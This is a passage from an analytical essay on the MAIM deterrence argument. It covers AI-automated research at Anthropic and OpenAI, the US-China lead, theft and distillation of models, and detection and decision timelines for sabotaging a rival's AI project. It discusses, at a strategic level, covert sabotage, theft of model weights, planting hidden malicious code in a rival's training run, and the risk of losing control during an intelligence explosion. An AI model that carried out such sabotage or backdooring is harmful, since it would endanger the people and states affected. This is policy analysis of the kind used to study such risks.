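Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude can lead work while people supervise it, so the measure doesn't show how much research happens without them. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

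This 26% share is too small to explain a doubling of the pace by itself. Suppose it refers to the time the work would once have taken. If Claude now did that share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The rest of METR's estimate would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which agrees with what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

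The index has risen so quickly that some people extrapolate it to full automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calculated that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of the year. We can't tell from the curve whether the remaining tasks resemble those Claude already leads. If the last tasks are choosing a research direction and deciding whether a result is true, progress on the index could slow sharply just before the point that matters most for deterrence.

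OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene.

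An intern can be useful without speeding up research much if a senior researcher still has to define each task, step in halfway and judge the outcome. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is closer to what proponents of deterrence have in mind. The Indian Express reports that the company claims to be "making strong progress" toward it.

### Results that the authors rejected

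In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research without that kind of direction. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the outcome was similar.

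In the experiment, the agents could build and run a study but could not produce one that experts accepted. That fits the worry that research judgment will be among the last tasks to be automated. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. Anthropic has also finished training several stronger models since July. The case studies are better evidence of the agents' limits in mid-2026 than of how long those limits will last.

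Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a broader case against acceleration in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). On his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks have stayed flat while its models' scores on many public tests have risen sharply. If he is right, models can improve greatly at well-specified problems without getting better at the work that would speed up their own development.

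Naam and METR could both be right, because Naam looked at how well OpenAI's models do research tasks, while METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve. AI assistance could double the pace of improvement at one company even if another company's models made no progress on the hardest research tasks. But Naam's reading counts against extrapolating from test scores to full automation, because it suggests that the skills models still lack may not be improving along with the rest.

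### Which premise the data support

These findings bear most directly on premise 1, that AI research uses its own output. If METR is even roughly right, AI from earlier research is now speeding up the development of later AI. This doesn't show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues thought it probably couldn't yet.

METR also looked for limits that might stop progress over the following 12 months and found no evidence of major ones in algorithms, data, or computing for training or experiments. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. METR's list doesn't include human judgment, the limit that full automation would remove according to premise 2. That premise can't be tested with the available data, because no company has reported running its research without people. We can't infer from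 a doubling of the pace under human direction whether removing the humans would double it again, multiply it by ten or barely change it.

The data are even further from testing premise 3, that a small lead would grow into a decisive one, and premise 4, that rivals would have only months to respond. Both concern what would happen after a project had fully automated its research.

In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. By November, METR believed this had probably happened at Anthropic. A deterrent threat triggered only by full automation would not yet have applied there.

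## Could a lead of a few months become decisive?

Premise 3 of the deterrence argument is that the first project to fully automate its research turns a small lead into a decisive one. Simple arithmetic only partly supports this premise.

Suppose two projects improve their AI at the same pace, and one is three months ahead. When the leader automates its research, it starts making as much progress each month as it used to make in ten. The rival reaches the same point three months later. By then, the leader's lead in capability has grown from three months of progress at the old pace to 30.

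If the rival then automates and also reaches a multiplier of 10, the gap stops growing. The rival covers those 30 months of progress in three calendar months and continues to reach each milestone three months after the leader, although the capability gap is now ten times as large as before automation. The lead becomes decisive only if the leader keeps accelerating or takes decisive action before the rival has the same tools.

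The table shows the leader's advantage in months of progress at the old pace, assuming the rival follows the same path three months later. The multiplier on that pace is 10 for the first three months, then either stays at 10, doubles every three months or halves every three months.

| Months since the leader automated | Multiplier stays at 10 | Multiplier keeps doubling | Multiplier keeps halving |
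|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| 9 | 30 | 120 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 30 | 240 | 3.75 |

If the multiplier keeps doubling, after a year the rival is still only three months behind in time, but 20 years of ordinary progress behind. If it keeps halving, perhaps because the AI researchers run out of easy ideas, the lead is almost back to where it started.

Doubling every three months is a much steeper acceleration than in the earlier example where r, the returns to software research, was 1.2. In that example, a three-month lead would be worth about 26 months of ordinary software progress when the rival automated AI research, and nine months later it would be worth about 81 months.

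A leader that stopped accelerating would have three months to use its advantage. It might sabotage the rival's AI project to keep the rival from ever automating AI research. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists such sabotage among the possible uses of a large lead.

A state that can't automate its research at all is in a worse position. Each month, it falls another nine months behind a leader with a multiplier of 10. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its best models.

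### How far behind is China?

The actual lead is probably longer than three months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If the rival automated AI research seven months after the leader, and automation made progress 10 times as fast, the leader would make 70 months' worth of progress in that gap, or almost six years' worth.

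Other estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

These figures mostly measure the time between the releases of an American model and a Chinese model with a similar test score. Scores rise in jumps from one release to the next, so few models have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the measured gap depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it, the one scoring just below it, or a smooth trend line.

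Release dates can also understate the lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that this adds about two months to the lead.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. CAISI saw it widen, but the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, showed it holding roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might reach nine months. At the time, the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47.

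However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates the index. The researcher Sebastian Raschka used a fixed early version of a related index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an American model released only 64 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Because the measured gap depends so much on the method, a change of a month or two is weak evidence of who is gaining.

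The gap also varies by subject. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the top American models in mathematics but did much worse at hacking and abstract reasoning. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability on which leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

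None of this directly measures the lead used in the arithmetic, the time between the dates when two projects automate their research. That lead could be shorter than seven months, because most AI research is software work and, in ChinaTalk's view, the gap between Chinese and American companies is smallest in coding by AI agents. It could be longer if American companies already get more help from their own AI. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace and a Chinese rival does not, the rival falls behind by another month of progress every month, even before anyone has fully automated their research. But The Decoder reports that Chinese developers say their models are speeding up their research too.

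### Is the gap too small?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, criticize MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubt that either superpower would get far enough ahead to dominate the other. They argue that domination requires the state with the best AI to be far more powerful than everyone else. From 2022 to 2025, AI advanced without a sudden jump and China stayed about six months behind. If that continues, no country gets a large lead. They add that China could steal the leading models, and that nuclear forces would probably survive an attack assisted by AI.

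Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under full automation, the size of today's gap would no longer indicate the size of tomorrow's. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending the 2025 paper, argued that states are threatened by a gap in capability, and that faster progress can turn a small gap in time into a large gap in capability. The commenter therefore saw an attempted recursion as a bid for dominance in a way that other AI development might not be, but accepted that states would have less reason for sabotage if they were highly confident that the capability gap would stay small throughout.

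The arithmetic supports part of each position. A six-month lead can become five years of progress, as Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires, but the rival would still be only six months from having the same systems. The dispute is therefore about what a state could do with a large advantage that might last six months.

Nobody knows how large a lead would have to be to be decisive, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that no single step in capability may be enough. In their example, AI has numbered levels, and the leader has to reach level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. OpenAI released GPT-5 about thirty months after GPT-4, but a country with GPT-5 could not have imposed its will on one with GPT-4. The same amount of progress might matter much more if it started from AI that could already do world-class research, but nobody has a good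 way to measure how much more.

### Theft, copying and chips

A rival can shrink the lead by stealing the leader's model, without doing any research of its own. An AI model's learned behavior is stored in its weights, a set of files that a spy or hacker can copy. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five security levels, only the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that quick fixes would get them to level 4 or 5 within months.

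Suppose the rival in the first example steals the leader's newest model one month after the leader automates. The rival was still two months from being able to automate its own research, and the leader has already made ten months of progress beyond that point. The theft therefore gives the rival 12 months of progress at once and lets it start automating two months early. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article described theft as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. It may be the best form for a government that fears being left behind, because a stolen model gives that government its own AI researcher, whereas destroying a data center only delays the leader.

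A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The growth equation gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. If the rival has a sixteenth of the leader's chips, it can run a sixteenth as many copies of the same AI researcher. If the leader's multiplier is 10, the rival's would be only about 1.9 when λ, which measures how much extra research effort helps, is 0.6. It would be 4.7 when λ is 0.27, the value implied by the example of a million AI researchers in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Even after a perfect theft, the rival would fall behind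 by another five to eight months of progress every month, so it would have to go on stealing to keep up. The calculation leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and a shortage of those would slow the rival further.

A head start is worth much less to a state that has few chips. If the state with a sixteenth of the chips automated three months before its rival, the rival would overtake it about three weeks after automating if λ = 0.6, and in less than three months if λ = 0.27. The stock of chips could therefore decide the outcome even if the state with fewer chips automates first.

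Chinese companies have offset much of their disadvantage in chips by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

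ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that the American advantage in computing should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead. Ideas also spread when researchers read each other's blog posts and talk at parties. A company that waits a few months can often buy the same training data for much less.

Much of this help might disappear during a recursion. A company like Quarry has no customers, so nobody can buy its model's outputs and train on them. If AI systems produced the new ideas inside a data center, fewer people could publish them or take them to a competitor. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. A 13-month lead multiplied by 10 is almost 11 years of progress. A recursion could therefore increase both the leader's speed and the number of months by which its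 rival trails, although theft would still help the rival. But a company that stopped selling access to its models would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

American companies and officials are already trying to stop the copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and that one of them, Zhipu, has allegedly delayed releases as a result. If these measures work, the lead could grow even if nobody fully automates research.

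### From better software to power over other states

A state with a large lead in AI would still have to turn that lead into power over other states. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. In the first, "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Their examples include much better drones and a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

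The second level is a strategic monopoly, which would also require the state to overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. The paper suggests that AI might help by improving missile defenses, finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or creating deceptions that leave an enemy unsure what is happening. Hendrycks and Khoja think such weapons matter less than the ability to develop and field new ones faster than anyone else.

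However, the speed multiplier applies to AI research, not to factories. Someone still has to build and test the interceptors or drones and teach soldiers to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Slow progress in robotics could keep factories from making them fast enough.

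Suppose a weapon takes two years to build, and the rival's AI produces the same design three months after the leader's. If both states build at the same speed, the leader has the weapon to itself for only three months. If the rival builds faster, the leader may never have it alone. China might build faster, since it installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

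Testing is especially hard for a weapon that has to work against an entire nuclear arsenal the first time anyone uses it. Suppose a state's missile shield has a 99% chance of stopping any one warhead, and a rival fires 300. If each interception is independent of the others, about three warheads get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is about 5%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, there is a 26% chance that at least one gets through. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American program to intercept nuclear missiles, cost a great deal and failed to produce an impermeable defense. They mention this to show how hard it is to defend against weapons of mass destruction, but it also counts against one of their own examples of a superweapon.

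Cyberweapons would avoid most of these delays, because a state can copy software instantly and use it over existing networks. American models have also recently had a large advantage in hacking. But the paper classifies cyberweapons as subnuclear. A state with only a three-month lead could probably deploy new software more easily than the hardware needed to disarm a nuclear power. AI might find submarines or launchers in data from existing sensors, but the leading state would still have to destroy nearly all of them with weapons it already had.

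Delaney believes that even a state with superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, at least early on. It would have to disable its rival's weapons before the rival noticed and acted. Hackers might be unable to reach the systems that control a launch, since a government can isolate those systems from outside networks. Delaney expects more speculative methods of physically blocking launches to miss some missiles. Dozens of warheads could survive, and the attacked state would probably fire them.

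He also distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that allows victory with little loss. A state certain to defeat China might still decide not to attack, because war would interrupt its economic growth, end profitable trade and put some of its cities at risk. China couldn't safely count on that restraint, but these risks lower the chance that a decisive lead would end in conquest.

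Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might find a way around nuclear deterrence that nobody has thought of. Their 2025 paper lists "unknown unknowns" among the possible superweapons. It also suggests that a first-mover advantage might last for years or indefinitely, which would give the state time to build factories and test weapons.

A claim about unknown weapons can't be disproved, but its proponents can't say how likely it is. This argument is most persuasive if the leader keeps accelerating, since a rival decades behind in AI might have little idea what to defend against. If the lead stays at a few months, Delaney's case is stronger, because the rival would probably catch up before the leader overcame the obstacles he describes. A rival might still find subnuclear dominance intolerable, but if it kept its nuclear weapons, it could threaten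 to use them rather than give in completely.

### How sure would a rival have to be?

For a lead of a few months to become decisive, the leader must either keep widening its capability advantage, through accelerating research or far more chips, or find a decisive use for it before the rival catches up. It must also protect its model weights from theft and stay in control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no state has a decisive advantage if nobody controls the systems, and that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely. Finally, the leader must turn better software into a form of coercion that its rivals' nuclear weapons can't prevent.

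If each of these four conditions had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 6% of the time. The probabilities are invented, and the conditions probably do depend on one another. But someone who thinks a decisive lead is unlikely can still consider the danger serious.

For Hendrycks and Khoja, the possibility is reason enough to act. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government would need to be very confident that AI was about to give its rival a decisive advantage before it took hostile and threatening action. How confident it has to be depends on what it plans to do. Acting is worthwhile, in expectation, if

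p > C / (e · L)

Here p is the probability that the lead would become decisive, C is what the government expects to lose by acting, e is the chance that acting prevents the outcome, and L is the loss if the rival gains a decisive advantage. Suppose a government sets L at 100 and e at 50% for any action. If C is 1 for covert sabotage, sabotage makes sense whenever p is above 2%. If C is 30 for a missile strike, because the leading state might retaliate, p has to be above 60%. The mere possibility of a decisive lead can justify the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but a strike on a nuclear power requires something closer to Wildeford and Delaney's standard.

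Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. That figure is not the chance that a lead of a few months would have this result. He also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. A government that shared their doubts might set p too low to justify even sabotage.

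For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. If the leading country can't say how many months ahead it needs to be to stay safe, its rival is unlikely to know how large a lead would be decisive.

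A low standard of proof also makes it harder to reserve the threat for full automation. If automation only doubles the speed of research, a seven-month lead becomes 14 months of progress at the old pace, and a project with far more chips can extend its lead while people still choose the experiments. A government that would order sabotage over a 2% chance of a decisive lead might therefore see enough risk in partial automation. It would have reason to wait only if it believed the chance rose steeply once people were no longer involved in the research.

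## Could a rival notice and act in time?

According to premise 4, rivals would have little time between the first signs of a recursion and the point at which they could no longer usefully intervene. For a threat of sabotage to be worth anything, they must still have enough. A rival can stop a recursion only if

detect + assess + decide + act + effect < W

W is the warning time, from the first detectable sign to the point when intervention no longer helps. The terms on the left are the times a government needs to notice a sign, work out what it means, choose a response, carry it out and slow the project down.

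Suppose, for illustration, that a government takes 60 days to detect a recursion, 30 to assess it, 30 to decide and 14 to act, for a total of 134 days, and that its attack takes effect at once. If the project does research at 10 times the old pace, it makes about 3.7 years of progress at that old pace before the attack. If its speed doubles after three months, it makes almost five years of progress, and if its speed halves then, about three. Over so short a period, the initial jump in speed matters more than whether research keeps accelerating.

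### From the first sign to the attack

A recursion is hard to detect because it is a way of using chips, which is difficult to observe from outside a data center. Satellites can find a large data center and help analysts estimate its power use, but Harbor and Quarry, the two invented companies with the same model, might look identical from above. A rival would probably need a spy, a hacked internal network or an inspector to learn that people no longer chose the experiments. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes giving the US government more visibility into automated AI research, which suggests that even the home government sees too little of it.

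Some writers on deterrence think this problem alone could defeat the proposal. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will know how far their rivals have got and will recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

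Inspections would help, and the 2025 paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat that is supposed to produce them. The state could instead threaten other assets until the rival allows inspections, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

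A government that reacts to weaker signs can detect a recursion sooner, but it will have more false alarms. Suppose that one in ten large projects is a recursion, and that a sign such as a sudden fall in the computing power sold to customers appears in 90% of recursions and 20% of ordinary projects. Then two out of three projects that show the sign are ordinary.

Analysts have to find out whether people are really no longer involved in the research and whether it is making progress. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still had only a rough estimate of how fast the company was progressing. A foreign intelligence service working from stolen fragments would probably need more than thirty days. It might need less time if it only had to learn who approves the experiments, since one good source could answer that.

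*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research organization, in which policy experts advised a simulated US government. They first learned of a $200 billion Chinese program to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have built it already and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. RAND's Rich Girven lists rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly among the needs that came up repeatedly.

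Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues note would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Those processes exist partly to catch mistakes, so a government that skips them to save 20 days is more likely to attack the wrong target.

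Governments can prepare some of their response in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Delaney suggests that anyone who favors MAIM should want contingency plans ready in case leaders suddenly decide to stop a rival. An agreed trigger also saves time, because leaders have already settled what they will respond to and need only confirm that it has happened.

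The last term, effect, may be the hardest to make small. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If a fully automated project has a multiplier of 10, and λ, which measures how much extra research effort helps, is 0.6, losing 11% of the chips that run its AI researchers would cut the multiplier only to about 9.3. An attacker would have to disable about 98% of those chips to return the project to its pace before automation. Losing chips that run experiments as well would slow the project further.

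Developers can also restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy, and the ideas the AI researchers have already found survive if a building is destroyed. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay for MIRI, reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often covertly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows the projects but doesn't stop them. He had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in an exercise. He admits that the sample is limited, and the results of such exercises depend on what their designers assume about sabotage.

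An attack could succeed without stopping the project permanently. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months, which would cut a seven-month lead to one month. He also suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so, which could leave the United States unable to trust its own model for military work. A believable claim would take effect immediately. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years, so a project might be unable to replace what it lost.

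Escalating gradually also uses up warning time. A state starts with mild measures to give its rival a chance to back down, but it has to wait after each step to see whether it worked. If covert sabotage, an overt cyberattack and a physical strike each take 14 days to carry out and 30 days to judge, the three together take 132 days. Adding the 120 days already spent on detecting, assessing and deciding brings the total to 252 days, or almost seven years of progress at a multiplier of 10. A state with less warning than that would have to skip steps, although gradual escalation is one of the main reasons proponents give for thinking MAIM safer than an unregulated race.

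### How long governments have taken

States have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. In Cuba, the United States went from clear evidence to a settlement in only two weeks. A U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites on October 14, 1962, and analysts identified the missiles the next day. President Kennedy learned of them on October 16 and announced a naval blockade on October 22. On October 28, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

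The total time was longer, because the first missiles had reached Cuba by mid-September. On September 19, American intelligence estimated that Moscow was unlikely to station them there. During the crisis, American officials also did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had tactical nuclear warheads, which could have made an invasion catastrophic.

Israel bombed a Syrian reactor on September 6, 2007, about six months after Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the building. Syria had begun to build it around 2001. Israel shared its evidence with the United States in the spring of 2007. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush declined in July to bomb it. Israel needed to destroy the reactor before it began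 running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material.

American officials had far more time to consider China's nuclear program, which they debated from 1960 to 1964. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about acting together against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. China tested its first bomb a month later, on October 16. In August, intelligence analysts had expected no test before the end of the year.

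The United States knew about China's nuclear program for years, so warning time was not the main constraint. Officials disagreed about how much a small Chinese arsenal would matter and whether preventing it was worth a war. A government that detected a recursion might hesitate for the same reasons. It could spend most of its warning time arguing about whether a small lead becomes decisive (premise 3).

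Three cases are too few to estimate how long a government would take to respond to AI, and the comparison fails in several ways. Analysts in 1962 could recognize a Soviet missile in a photograph, but a photograph can't show whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments. Syria's reactor took six years to build, so Israel lost little by deliberating for six months. In the same six months, a recursion that sped up research tenfold would make five years of progress. Bombing the reactor also destroyed what worried Israel, whereas an AI company can copy its model to another site.

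Neither Syria in 2007 nor China before October 1964 could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could during the Cuban crisis, and Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to back down, but a government facing a recursion might not be able to wait that long. Still, some of the old delays may shrink, because intelligence agencies can now use AI to sort through what they collect. Even a rival seven months behind in AI would have quite capable AI for this work.

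### Days, months or years

Abecassis and the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) disagree about how long a recursion, in which AI systems automate AI research, would take. Hendrycks wrote in a post, which MIRI quotes, that it would likely take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replied that others find it plausible that a recursion could go too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. He gave no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja used the phrase "days to weeks" when they summarized his argument. Their own answer was months to years, and they didn't name the projections behind it.

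Models of automated research mostly support a duration of "months to years", since ten doublings of software efficiency took between seven and 14 months in the earlier example. But a rival could succeed or fail within that range. If it needs 134 days to respond, three months of warning is too short, while a year leaves more than seven months to spare.

A rival's warning time can be shorter or longer than the time a recursion takes to produce superintelligence. It starts with the first detectable sign, which may come weeks after the company hands its research over to AI systems. It can end before superintelligence arrives, e.g. if those systems have already become good enough at network defense to keep saboteurs out. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can prevent the strike. The warning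 time could also be longer than the recursion. Automation is gradual, so a rival may have been watching for a year before the last people leave the research, and the leader may need years to build the weapons that would make its advantage decisive.

Abecassis also argues that even if a recursion takes months, a rival that waits until a company deploys AI systems capable of it has waited as long as it possibly could and has little margin for error. He compares this to nuclear "breakout", the step from a permitted activity to a weapon. Autonomous software development is permitted, but the same systems might soon produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He thinks this step is so short that no state could realistically monitor closely enough or respond fast enough.

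This is the stronger half of his case, because ordinary mistakes would be enough to make a government act too late. With six months of warning, the government in the example would finish about seven weeks early. It would be too late if detection took 120 days instead of 60, or if leaders spent three months deciding. Intelligence services have had longer delays than these, as in Syria, where they overlooked a building for about six years.

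The earlier red line that Hendrycks and Khoja offer as a fallback would give rivals more time, but it would also greatly weaken the case for treating recursion itself as *the* trigger.

### Too fast or too slow

Delaney points out that AI could take off too fast for China to see it coming, or too slowly for the United States to gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years probably gives China time to notice and respond. An unexpected jump, perhaps from a large algorithmic breakthrough, could still catch China off guard, though he would be surprised by one because progress has been fairly steady.

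How long a rival can take to respond before it is too late depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the first sign appears on the day the leader automates its research, the rival needs 134 days to respond, and the rival would automate its own research seven months after the leader.

| Warning time | Result of a 134-day response | The rival's own research when the warning time ends |
|---|---|---|
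| 1 month | About 15 weeks too late | Not yet automated |
| 6 months | About 7 weeks to spare | Not yet automated |
| 1 year | More than 7 months to spare | Automated for 5 months |
| 2 years | More than 19 months to spare | Automated for 17 months |

In the last two rows, the rival could keep working instead of resorting to sabotage, and automate its own research before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. The threat of sabotage is clearly both possible and needed only if the warning time is between 134 days and about seven months, a range of less than three months. If detection takes another 60 days, the range shrinks to less than three weeks.

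The upper limit is not firm. If the leader's research keeps accelerating, a rival that automates seven months later still falls further behind in capability, so following is no longer a safe alternative to attacking. A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's chips also can't catch up by automating, so it has reason to attack even if the recursion would take two years. The trigger is therefore useful over the widest range of recursion times when the leader has far more computing power than its rival, which is roughly the United States' current position relative to China.

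Proponents who want to stay inside this range have to assume that rivals can finish their response before the warning time runs out, that those rivals can't protect themselves by following the leader, and that sabotage would undo enough of the leader's progress to matter. Critics dispute these assumptions for opposite reasons. Abecassis worries that a recursion could be too fast for rivals to respond in time. Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers the chance of absolute dominance.

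Abecassis and Mazarr disagree about the pace, and a government that doesn't know who is right has to prepare for both possibilities. It might threaten sabotage and then learn that the recursive self-improvement had finished before its agencies noticed, or attack a data center over a lead that would have faded on its own.

Deterrence also depends on how soon the leader expects to finish. A company that expects to finish in six weeks has little reason to fear a threat that takes 134 days to carry out. The leader probably knows more about its own speed than the rival does. The threat could therefore fail to deter the fastest projects, which a rival most needs to stop, even if it would deter slower ones.

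### Attacking too early

About a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state with little warning time may attack before it knows what it is attacking. Mazarr has since restated their case. On this argument, a state has no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack, and its intelligence on a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

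We can make the pressure to attack early more precise. Suppose that another month of spying would reveal for certain whether a suspicious project is a recursion that would become decisive. A government does better by attacking now than by waiting if

C · (1 − p) < p · L · (e₁ − e₂)

As before, p is the probability that the danger is real, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss if the rival gains a decisive advantage. The chance that an attack succeeds is e₁ now and e₂ in a month. The left side is the expected cost of attacking a harmless project. The right side is the expected loss from waiting a month, when an attack is less likely to succeed.

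If L is 100 and p is 20%, the project is probably harmless. With covert sabotage at a cost of 1, the government should still act immediately if waiting a month would lower the sabotage's chance of success by more than four percentage points. If the warning time is several years, a month makes little difference and the government can wait. If the warning time is three months, waiting a month probably lowers the chance by much more than four points, so the government should sabotage the project even though it thinks the project is probably harmless.

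Evidence this weak would not justify an immediate missile strike, whose downside is set at 30, however much time waiting would lose. With p at 50%, the government should strike at once if waiting would lower the chance of success by more than 30 points, say from 80% to below 50%. As warning time shrinks, careless sabotage therefore becomes likely well before careless war does. But this assumes that sabotage has little downside for the attacker. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended.

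Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might attack prematurely but deny that MAIM creates this danger. They argue that any race to superintelligence would push states toward early or mistaken escalation, because states would have a poor view of their rivals' progress and breakthroughs could come suddenly. In their view, MAIM reduces the danger by offering states talks about red lines, a ladder of limited responses and eventually inspections.

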